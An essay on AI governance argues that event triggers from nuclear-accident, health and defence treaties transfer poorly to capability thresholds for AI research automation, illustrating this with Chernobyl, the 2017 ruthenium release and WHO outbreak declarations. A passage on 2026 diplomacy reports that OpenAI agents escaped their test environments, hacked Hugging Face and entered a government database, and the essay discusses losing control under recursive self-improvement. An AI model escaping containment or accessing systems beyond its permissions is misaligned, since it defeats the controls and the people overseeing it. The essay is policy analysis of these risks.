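# Why event triggers in nuclear and health treaties transfer poorly to AI capability thresholds

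## What a treaty trigger is and why one is proposed for AI research automation

A treaty trigger is a condition, written into the agreement, that activates certain duties when it is met. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government must report an accident to its neighbours only if a nuclear site under its control releases, or looks likely to release, radioactive material that could cross the border. NATO members are obliged to help one another only after an armed attack. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules for reporting outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), emergency measures apply only to outbreaks serious enough to threaten other countries. Each of these is an event trigger, because something that happens on a particular date sets it off. Many other treaty duties, such as a ban on testing a weapon or a duty to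 admit inspectors, are standing obligations, which apply all the time.

Some proposals for governing AI borrow the idea of a treaty trigger. Governments, or the developers that train the most capable models, would agree now to slow down, pause or allow inspections once AI reaches a stated level of ability or effect, called a capability threshold. In late 2026, much of the debate is about a threshold for AI research automation, which means the share of AI development work done by AI systems themselves and the effect of this on the pace of progress.

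States like dormant duties because they can promise to do later what they would refuse to do now, and may never have to do it. A government that would resist foreign questions about how it runs its power stations day to day can still promise to warn its neighbours after an accident. When they sign, the parties don't know which of them will give help and which will need it, so fair terms are easier to accept. They also settle those terms in advance rather than during an emergency, when hours matter and everyone can see what they stand to lose.

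The same reasoning makes a trigger attractive for AI. A government that believes slowing its own companies now would give a rival the lead might promise to slow them later, provided the rival promises the same and both can tell when the agreed condition has been met. Because the duty applies only once that happens, the dispute shifts from whether to act to whether the condition has been met, so the agreement depends heavily on how the parties design the trigger.

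### The six parts of a trigger

A working trigger has six parts, and existing treaties supply an example of each.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | What has to happen | A release of radioactive material that could affect another country |
| Observer | Who notices | Monitoring stations that pick up radiation in the air |
| Decider | Who declares that it has happened | The head of the WHO, who can declare a public health emergency of international concern, the organisation's formal alarm |
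| Clock | How quickly the next step must follow | A country has 24 hours after assessing a serious outbreak to notify the WHO |
| Consequence | What the parties must then do | Each NATO member assists the one under attack with the action it deems necessary |
| Ending | How the duty becomes dormant again | The WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless its head extends them |

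A determination is the decider's formal decision that a trigger has been met, which is a separate step from noticing the event. Many laboratories may know about an outbreak for weeks before anyone with the authority to declare an emergency does so. If a treaty makes a duty depend on a determination, the duty does not apply during those weeks.

An imaginary AI treaty clause might require that, once AI systems do nine-tenths of the research at any developer, all developers stop training larger models within thirty days, until inspectors certify that the work is under control. The clause leaves out who measures AI's share of the research and who announces that it has passed the threshold, though it looks complete because it has a condition, a deadline, a consequence and a way to end. Drafters who start from the danger think first about what should trigger the duty and what the duty should be,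 so these two roles are the easiest parts to leave blank.

### Why research automation gets singled out

To build an AI model, people write code, design experiments, run them on large numbers of computers, read the results and decide what to try next. AI systems now do part of this work. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on its own operation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. These figures cover only coding, so they don't measure how much of the research as a whole AI does.

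The most extreme form of AI research automation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The institute called it highly uncertain how far the process would go and whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript.

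One direct reason for concern is that people have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong when AI builds its successors with little human input. Anthropic itself said that this could raise the risk of losing control. The other reason is about time, and it applies to every other danger from AI.

Suppose a dangerous AI ability, such as competent help with designing a pathogen, is N years away at the old pace of progress, and governments need P years to prepare for it. The acceleration factor, *a*, is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier baseline period, so at a factor of 2, progress that used to take two years takes one. If *a* holds steady, the ability arrives in N/*a* years, and governments are ready in time only if N/*a* is at least P. If N is six and P is three, governments have three years to spare at the old pace and none at a factor of 2. At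 a factor of 3, the ability arrives in two years, one year before governments are ready.

This calculation is the same for any danger. Research automation is treated separately from abilities such as hacking or biology because it makes them arrive sooner. AI may also shorten P by helping with safety research, but it seems unlikely to do much to shorten the time a parliament takes to pass a law or a treaty takes to collect ratifications. If better models do more of the research on the models after them, *a* will rise over time.

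Anthropic responded by asking for the "option" to slow or temporarily pause frontier development through some global coordination mechanism. It gave few details beyond a loose comparison with the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. An option to slow down later is effectively a dormant duty. Critics doubted that the company meant it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that it was not "a genuine call to slow down" and put the chance of any slowdown at zero. The warning also came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. These are fair reasons to be wary of Anthropic, and they bear on whether developers would ever accept a pause, but much less on whether faster research would bring other dangers sooner.

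### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

World leaders met for the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed a July incident in which a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

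Two days earlier, leaders and foreign ministers from twenty countries, along with the President of the European Commission, had issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore were among the first signatories; the United States and China were not. Most of the text concerns duties that would always apply, such as mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. But in the last point, the signatories ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

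The call outlines a trigger in which crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting, but it does not specify the threshold. Its reference to verification may imply an observer. It does not specify who would decide whether the threshold had been crossed, what time limits would apply, or how the response would end. These are minor omissions in a one-page appeal that only asks governments to "explore" the idea.

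Civil society groups asked for more and explicitly named research automation. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued on 24 September with CeSIA and The Future Society, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely. It objected that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits". In terms of the six parts, developers currently write the condition and act as both observer and decider. The statement asked governments to use the companies' limits as a starting point for a common, independently verified threshold, and to begin negotiating immediately on international thresholds and an authority able to verify them. It also called for auditors who choose the scope of their own tests, and for "appropriate shutdown mechanisms" as part of an international response to a crisis.

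In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, backed an appeal by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Brakel called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. An immediate limit would need no trigger. Brakel also asked for investment in hardware verification technology that a later deal between China and the United States could rely on.

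Those two governments have agreed on something much narrower. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that Presidents Trump and Xi had ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The White House then released a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which both sides would call "super intelligence". China confirmed both, and its state news agency briefly reported the news in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. It is also unclear what notice each side would give the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Even if those gaps were filled, the channel would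 respond to incidents, which happen at a particular time. A steady rise in the share of research that AI does would not obviously give either side a reason to use the channel.

Washington has also set a limit on such talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two sides' positions had changed little by November. Trump and Xi did agree that month that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides hold to it, the principle applies at all times and needs no triggering event.

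Britain has made a similar proposal. On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham called on nations to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to make AI safety central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 through a proposed "Manchester Compact" covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Incident reporting would need an event trigger, which would require a definition of an incident, while the other two would be continuous duties.

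No international agreement in force contains a trigger tied to AI research automation. The September call is an appeal, the Manchester Compact is a proposal, and the channel between Washington and Beijing has no published condition for its use. Anyone who wants such a trigger would have to draft a new one, and the nuclear, health and defence treaties are the obvious models.

### The argument against copying the design

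The case that these models transfer poorly to AI has five premises and a conclusion. Treaty triggers work because the event that sets them off is:

1. discrete, and
2. visible from outside.

AI research automation, by contrast:

3. rises gradually,
4. is measured mainly by developers, and
5. can be concealed.

So a trigger copied from those treaties will fire late, be disputed or never fire.

An event is "discrete" here if it has a date before which the condition plainly does not hold and after which it plainly does. It is "visible from outside" if it produces an outside signal, meaning evidence that others can gather without the responsible party's cooperation. Premises 4 and 5 are separate claims because a developer can be the main or only source of the measurements without hiding anything, though a dishonest developer may keep a second set of figures.

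A trigger can fail for several reasons. When the measured quantity rises gradually, there is no obvious day on which to act, and a decision-maker who waits for certainty will act after the threshold has been crossed. Delay matters more here than it would elsewhere, because at an acceleration factor of 3, four months of hesitation allows as much progress as a year did before. Disputes are likely when the figures come from a company with a financial stake in the result, or from a government that suspects its rival of withholding information. If a developer conceals the work well enough, outsiders have nothing to dispute and the treaty obligation is not triggered.

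The argument assumes that treaty triggers work because the events they cover have a clear date and a signal visible from outside. If some triggers have worked well for hazy or hidden events, that assumption is wrong, and a trigger for AI research automation might not need either feature. If triggers have often failed even when the event was obvious, the problem is not specific to AI, and there is less in the treaties worth copying. The conclusion applies only to a trigger copied from treaties about accidents, outbreaks and attacks. It does not rule out a proxy trigger, set on something easier to measure than the danger itself, such as computing power or spending, and it does not apply to standing obligations.

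## Radiation releases and detection from outside

A radioactive cloud that drifts over a border gives the neighboring country clear evidence of a release, which it can measure with its own instruments. Detection alone does not establish attribution (who caused the release) or severity (how bad it is). A government can be certain that a reactor has leaked without knowing which one, or whether the leak will soon stop.

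Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the duty to notify starts with what the country where the accident happened knows and how it interprets that information. The wording of the duty doesn't mention outside signals, even though governments wrote the convention because of a radioactive cloud. They adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, and it entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including Russia, China and the United States.

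### What the convention requires

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents at any nuclear reactor "wherever located", at plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, and at radioactive waste sites. It also covers the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive materials in medicine, industry and research, and the radioactive power sources on some spacecraft. It does not list nuclear weapons, but under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 leaves out.

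The convention applies to accidents from which a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur". A government may therefore have to warn its neighbours before anything has escaped, for example when a reactor has lost its cooling and the operators don't expect to restore it. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no threshold for this in dose, quantity of material or concentration in the air, so somebody has to judge whether a given leak is significant.

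Once the condition is met, Article 2 requires the state to notify "forthwith" every country that the release may physically affect, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna. It can do so directly or through the agency. This first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and its location. Fuller data must follow "promptly":

- the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
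- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable
- the weather now and in the forecast, and the results of radiation monitoring
- the protective measures that the state has taken or plans to take

The state only has to share the data it has at the time and must add to it as the emergency develops, so it can't properly delay the first message until it understands what went wrong.

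All of this falls on the state whose facility had the accident, which also makes the first assessment. The IAEA passes messages on, but the convention gives no one, including the agency, the power to determine that a notifiable accident has happened when that state denies it. The dispute procedure is too slow to give a neighbour timely warning of a radioactive cloud. A neighbour that suspects a breach can ask for consultations, but it can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only after a year without a settlement, and only if neither country has opted out of that procedure.

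Article 8 comes closest to addressing a state's failure to report. It lets a country that has no nuclear activities, but borders a nuclear state outside the convention, ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible. The drafters thus offered monitoring from across the border as a substitute for a neighbour's commitment to report.

### Chernobyl and the alarm at Forsmark

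The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The next day, some of the 25 stations that Sweden had run since around 1960 to track fallout from weapons tests began to record rising radiation, but nobody reacted. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the authorities began to collect those readings systematically only on Monday, after the alarm had come from elsewhere.

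The Forsmark nuclear plant is on the coast north of Stockholm, more than a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl. At 7:30 on Monday morning, its operations manager heard that radiation detectors had reacted to an employee's shoes, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. About an hour later, the managers raised the alert level and sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. Snihs (1986), in *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident*, told an IAEA conference that autumn that the plant's instruments showed no sign of an accident, but the staff acted as if there had been one. For a few hours, the Swedes suspected that the release they had detected came from their own country.

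The radiation protection institute heard from Forsmark at around 10:00 and convened its emergency task force at 10:30. Shortly afterwards it learned of abnormal readings at Studsvik, a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast, and Finland and Denmark confirmed similar readings. A leak at Forsmark was unlikely to explain abnormal readings over such a wide area.

Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a separate network of air filters to check for secret nuclear tests, got the news at 12:15. Its staff analysed a filter just taken from the Stockholm station. The proportions of radioactive substances on it pointed to a reactor accident and ruled out a bomb. The institute also received a calculation each morning of the path that air had taken to Sweden, and that day the air had come over Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics. By about 13:00, the institute had excluded every Swedish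 reactor and named five candidate sites in the Soviet Union. Chernobyl was one of them, but Swedish scientists first suspected Ignalina in Lithuania, a large plant much closer to Sweden, according to Jensen and Lindhe in *Monitoring the fallout* (1986).

Time magazine reported that Soviet officials spent six hours denying that anything had happened. A television newsreader then read out a four-sentence statement at 9:00 p.m. Moscow time on Monday, almost 68 hours after the explosion and about eleven and a half hours after the alarm at Forsmark. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that measures were under way, that those affected were getting help and that the government had set up a commission. It did not mention radiation. It also left out when the accident had happened, how much material had escaped and where the wind was taking it, all of which Article 5 of the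 convention would soon require.

The Soviet government could control its newspapers, but a reactor fire releases evidence into the air. Splitting uranium produces a mixture of radioactive substances that is hard to mistake for natural radioactivity, and Swedish laboratories identified around forty of these substances on the early filters. Detectors can register amounts far too small to hurt anyone. Several governments owned the detectors, so Moscow could not suppress the findings by persuading a single authority to keep quiet.

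Radiation also suits a treaty trigger well because the material that endangers another country is the same material that country can detect. A release that matters to another country is, almost by definition, one that reaches it, and a country with decent instruments will measure what arrives. It cannot measure severity at the source in the same way. Sweden could establish that outdoor radiation near the town of Gävle had risen about a hundredfold, but it could not tell from filters in Stockholm whether the reactor was still burning, and a second, weaker cloud reached the country around 9 May.

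### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

At Chernobyl, detection led to an admission within a day, but in autumn 2017 it led to none. On Monday 2 October, a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106 in the air to the Ring of Five, an informal network that now links laboratories in 22 countries. Ruthenium-106 is a by-product of splitting uranium, has a half-life of about a year, and is not normally present in the atmosphere. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian reports followed that day. The concentrations were at least a hundred times the laboratories' detection limits, though even the European maximum, in Romania, posed no threat to health. On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and possible sources. All of them sent data, but none declared an accident or knew of a source.

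Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) worked out the origin mostly by elimination in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. A leaking reactor would have released many other substances, but the filters held almost nothing but ruthenium. Ruthenium sources for treating eye tumours are far too weak, since it would take more than 25 million of them to match the release of about 250 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). A satellite burning up on re-entry would have left more ruthenium at high altitude than near the ground, and mountain stations found the opposite. Romania had the highest readings, but the cloud reached stations across the country's 600-kilometre width at about the same time, so it must have travelled a long way and spread out before it arrived. That left a plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel,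 somewhere to the east.

To locate the source, researchers used weather records to trace the cloud backwards. In its simplest form, the method is an equation, *y* = *Mx*, where *y* is the list of measurements, *x* is the unknown amount released at each possible place and time, and *M* holds the share of each possible release that the winds would have carried to each instrument. A computer searches for the *x* that best fits the measurements, including those from stations that found nothing. Saunier and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, used this approach during the event and quickly arrived at the southern Urals, in Russia. Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues (2025), in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, were later able to locate the source using only 30 samples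 of rainwater and fallout, all collected more than 1,000 kilometres from the suspected site.

That site is Mayak, a large nuclear fuel reprocessing complex and the only nuclear facility in the region. Van Leuven and colleagues also compiled the earlier reconstructions. Of the six that located the source, five identified Mayak and the sixth gave a small area that contains it. All dated the release to between 23 and 26 September. Estimates of its size range from 130 to 1,100 terabecquerels, so reconstruction from outside established the place and date fairly precisely, but the severity only to within a factor of about eight.

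Russia has never accepted this. On 9 October, regional authorities in the Urals ruled out a local release. On 21 November, the Russian weather service said that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September, and Mayak immediately denied being the source. Officials later suggested that the source was a satellite. After the 2019 study appeared, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom gave its fullest reply, printed in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* (2019). Rosatom said that a leak of 250 terabecquerels would have set off alarms across the site, and that an independent laboratory had checked 250 employees and found no excess exposure. It also said that an international inquiry had concluded that an accidental release was "inconsistent with the established facts".

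The last claim goes too far. The inquiry, convened by a Russian institute, concluded in April 2018 that the data were insufficient to verify any of the explanations. Rosatom's other points deserve more weight, and Masson and colleagues concede that the soil evidence is thin. A French group that sampled the ground around Mayak could get no closer than about 16 kilometres, and only one of its eight samples stood out. Still, the case for the southern Urals is strong, and nobody has proposed a better candidate there than Mayak. Outsiders can't inspect the site's records or test its staff, so they can only infer that Mayak was very probably the source. According to Van Leuven and colleagues, no one had officially declared the release as of January 2025.

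It isn't clear that Russia broke the convention. The duty applies only to a release that could be significant for another state's radiological safety, and the levels over Europe were harmless. Article 1 sets no number for what counts as significant, so if Mayak was the source, Russian officials could have decided, in good faith or bad, that the accident fell below the threshold.

### How far detection enforces the duty

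There appears to be no reliable public count of how often states have formally notified others under Article 2. Such a count would include neither the 2017 release nor the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl. *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident* (IAEA, 2011) reports that Japan supplied information under Article 3, the voluntary clause. After an alert from its own seismic centre, the agency reached Japan's official contact point 95 minutes after the earthquake, without waiting for a formal notification. In the weeks that followed, 37 other countries sent it monitoring data. The agency notes that its emergency arrangements operate whether or not anyone invokes the conventions. Much of the useful work at Fukushima thus came from systems that were already running, such as the contact points that Article 7 requires states to keep available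 at all times and radiation monitors in other countries.

Outside detection puts pressure on a government to report a serious release, because it has to assume that its neighbours will find out within days and ask why it said nothing. That pressure was enough to force disclosure in 1986, when the fallout was heavy and the fire was still burning, but not in 2017, when the cloud was harmless and had gone within weeks. Better instruments would not have changed the outcome in 2017, since those in use were already far better than the instruments of 1986.

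Outside detection also does not help with the releases "likely to occur" that Article 1 covers. Until radioactive material escapes, a reactor in trouble may look much like one operating normally from across the border, so neighbouring countries depend entirely on the operator and its government to report the problem. Most proposals to limit AI research automation are meant to take effect before any harm is done, so they resemble this part of the convention, where outside detection comes too late to help.

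## Outbreaks and armed attacks as matters of judgement

Radiation releases are close to discrete events, because informed observers can agree on the date even if they disagree about the cause or severity. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at a known minute, and scientists later dated the 2017 ruthenium release to within a few days.

Outbreaks do much worse on this test than the argument against copying treaty triggers assumes. On 17 May 2026, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency of international concern. It is hard to say when the epidemic began. The earliest known suspected patient fell ill on 24 April. Health authorities first heard of the outbreak on 5 May, through social media, when 50 people had already died, according to African health officials cited in PBS's *WHO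 declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*. A WHO officer thought it had probably started "a couple of months ago", as Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*. The epidemic became international when two travellers tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, on 15 and 16 May. The date of 17 May is undisputed, but it marks Tedros's decision rather than the start of the epidemic.

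The start could be this unclear without anyone hiding anything. Ituri province was at war, and the early symptoms of Ebola resemble those of malaria and typhoid. The usual Ebola test, designed for a more common strain, missed the rare Bundibugyo strain, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could test for it. An epidemic also grows from a single infection, so for weeks the number of cases may not stand out from the ordinary level of fever and death. In that respect an outbreak is a gradual process, and health officials turn it into an event by putting a date on it.

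### From a sick patient to a formal alarm

Under the International Health Regulations, national governments make the first assessment. Every country must run a disease surveillance system and keep a national contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. Officials must assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Many governments fall short of these standing obligations. *Updating the International Health Regulations* (Patel and George, 2021) cites a survey in which two-thirds of countries had not met them, and the true share may be higher because governments grade themselves in such surveys.

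Officials then turn to Annex 2 of the regulations, which tells them what they must report. A single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) goes straight to the WHO, "irrespective of the context in which it occurs", in the words of WHO's *IHR Brief 2*. For other events, officials answer four questions, which appear in plain language in the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*:

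- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Does it carry a significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Is there also a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A government must notify the WHO of an event if the answer to at least two of the questions in the Annex 2 flow chart is yes. The flow chart, which Bahrain's Ministry of Health has published, lists some diseases that need particular attention, such as Ebola and dengue, and also applies the questions to events of unknown cause.

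The list of four diseases is as discrete as a rule about outbreaks can be, because a laboratory result has a date and another laboratory can repeat the test. But the list covers only diseases that somebody thought to include. SARS is there because of the 2002–2003 epidemic, and no list written in the summer of 2019 could have included COVID-19. The four questions cover new threats, but they use words like "serious" and "significant", which officials have to interpret.

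The 24-hour limit for sending the notice starts when officials assess the event, not when the first patient falls ill, so a government that learns of an outbreak months late can still meet the deadline. Getting approval also takes time. In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 national contact points. Nearly nine in ten called the limit reasonable, but 40 percent needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before they could notify anyone.

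The WHO may use reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors or foreign laboratories, without waiting for the notice, but it must then ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If it turns down an offer of help with the assessment, and the risk is large enough, the WHO can pass its information to other countries. Those countries must also report within 24 hours, as far as practicable, any evidence of patients, insects or goods that have carried a disease across a border. A sick traveller is an outside signal, like a radioactive cloud, but a less reliable one, because somebody has to travel, fall ill and get the right test.

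In the last step, the Director-General determines whether the event is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the affected government and seeks advice from an emergency committee of outside experts. If the government still disagrees after 48 hours of consultation, the Director-General hears the committee and then decides despite the objection. No one has this power under the nuclear notification convention. Governments probably accepted giving the Director-General this much power because a declaration leads only to temporary, non-binding recommendations.

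### How far officials agree

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether people who apply Annex 2 to the same facts reach the same answer. They sent short descriptions of ten fictitious events to 193 national contact points, of which 142 replied. For each event, the officials answered Annex 2's four questions and then decided whether their country should notify the WHO. Seven public health experts did the same exercise separately, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of them gave it.

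The experts judged five of the events notifiable. On each of those, at least 76 percent of contact points agreed with them, and the median was 82 percent. On the four events that the experts judged not notifiable, median agreement was 51 percent, about what random guessing would produce. The experts were split on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

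Officials agreed when the facts were stark, for example that drinking water full of arsenic was serious and that a SARS-like pneumonia that killed health workers was unusual. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue, a mosquito-borne disease that many tropical countries have every year. Whether such a rise is serious depends on its size, and the researchers concluded that only a numerical threshold would bring complete agreement. Half of the officials in the survey by Anema and colleagues thought that threshold values for particular diseases would make Annex 2 easier to use.

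Of the ten cases, the dengue case is the most like AI research automation. In both, a familiar quantity rises, and someone has to decide how large an increase matters. The result suggests that trained people with identical information will often disagree about that kind of question, even when none of them has a reason to mislead.

About 64 percent of the contact points also broke the two-of-four rule at least once, for example by answering yes to two questions and then deciding against notification. They tended to report too much, which Haustein and colleagues considered harmless as long as few notices come in. That is reasonable when the WHO can check a false alarm in a few hours, but over-reporting would be harder to accept if the trigger stopped the training of AI models.

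This kind of survey is limited because it records what officials thought they should report, not what their governments would let them report. A WHO audit from the same period found that, in practice, contact points were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues attributed this to poor surveillance, slow communication within governments, and political and economic worries, not to Annex 2.

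The judgements at the top of the system are no more uniform. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read 66 statements by the committees that advise the Director-General, covering nine outbreaks. They found that the committees often interpreted the three criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and failed to explain which ones an outbreak had met. A later study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025), extended the analysis to 101 statements, from April 2009 to November 2023, and reached the same conclusion. (PHEIC is the usual abbreviation for the formal alarm.)

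In 2009 the committee on H1N1 influenza backed an alarm at its first meeting while acknowledging gaps in the evidence, but a few years later the committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome cited the lack of established spread between people as a reason for not declaring one. During the Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018, the committee advised against an alarm at three meetings, although by the third it had accepted that cases in Uganda amounted to international spread. It changed its advice a month later, after a single case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people near the Rwandan border. Its members also wanted the world to pay attention, which is understandable but isn't one of the criteria. In 2022 the committee on mpox explicitly went through all three criteria but still could not agree, and Tedros overruled it, the first time a Director-General had done so.

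These studies rely on published statements, which may leave out much of what committee members discussed, and outbreaks differ enough that committees can be right to decide differently. Even so, the findings suggest that the date of an emergency depends on experts' judgement and not on the facts alone. Statements since COVID-19 have been almost three times as long on average as earlier ones, and they explain more of the reasoning. This makes a judgement easier to criticise, but there is little sign that it makes the next committee more likely to reach the same judgement.

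The Ebola determination of May 2026 is an example of a well-argued judgement. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) addresses the criteria one by one. Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, a proportion so high that laboratories were probably detecting only a small part of the epidemic. The statement acknowledges "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections. It also corrects an earlier version, which had included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, because a national laboratory repeated the test and got a negative result.

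Tedros declared the emergency before convening the emergency committee, which no Director-General had done before. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). His suspicion that the epidemic was far larger than the count proved justified. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, when the declaration was still in force.

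### Concealment, delay and an all-or-nothing alarm

SARS did much to shape the present regulations. The first known patients fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. The Chinese government told the WHO about the outbreak only on 11 February 2003, after rumours had reached the organisation, and reported 305 cases and five deaths. The delay broke no rule, because the regulations then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

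Concealment continued in Beijing. In early April the health minister put the number of cases in the capital at 12. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one hospital alone had about 60. On 20 April the government removed the minister and the city's mayor from their posts, and raised its count for Beijing from 37 to 339. Patel and George give the worldwide death toll as 774.

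The cover-up failed for much the same reason as the Soviet one in 1986. Patients crossed borders, and foreign doctors could examine them. Hospital staff inside China could also count the patients on their wards. But the first official report took about three months to arrive, compared with less than three days for Chernobyl, and the virus spread in the meantime. When governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, they extended the reporting duty to any dangerous disease and gave the WHO its right to act on unofficial information.

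COVID-19 tested those changes. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from the health authorities in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. They asked China for verification the next day and received details of 44 patients on 3 January. That was slower than the regulations require, but much faster than in 2003. Local authorities also continued to suppress information. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January.

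The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January, when China had fewer than 600 confirmed cases and other countries had only a handful. Its members agreed that the situation was urgent but split almost evenly on whether it was already an international emergency. The regulations then allowed only a yes or no answer, and *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* quotes the committee's complaint about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. Tedros did not declare an emergency. A week later, China had more than 7,000 confirmed cases, 18 other countries had found cases, and both the committee and Tedros changed their minds.

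An all-or-nothing alarm makes a divided committee more likely to wait. A member who thinks an outbreak deserves a serious warning, but not yet the highest one, cannot vote for that, so "not yet" counts as "no". (Since 2025 the regulations have had a second level of alarm, but it is higher than the existing one.) Patel and George write that people widely regard the declaration of 30 January as late, and that the delay wasted valuable time. The claim about wasted time is harder to establish, because many governments did little for weeks after the alarm, and an earlier one might not have changed much. Still, confirmed cases rose more than tenfold in the week the committee waited for clearer evidence, and a week's delay does serious harm in any process that grows this fast.

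Governments have a further reason to keep quiet, because other countries often respond to an honest report by closing their borders. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. The contact points that Anema and colleagues interviewed worried about needless travel and trade restrictions, alarm, and excessive media attention. In the accompanying survey, about a quarter feared that talking to the WHO early would unnecessarily alarm their own government.

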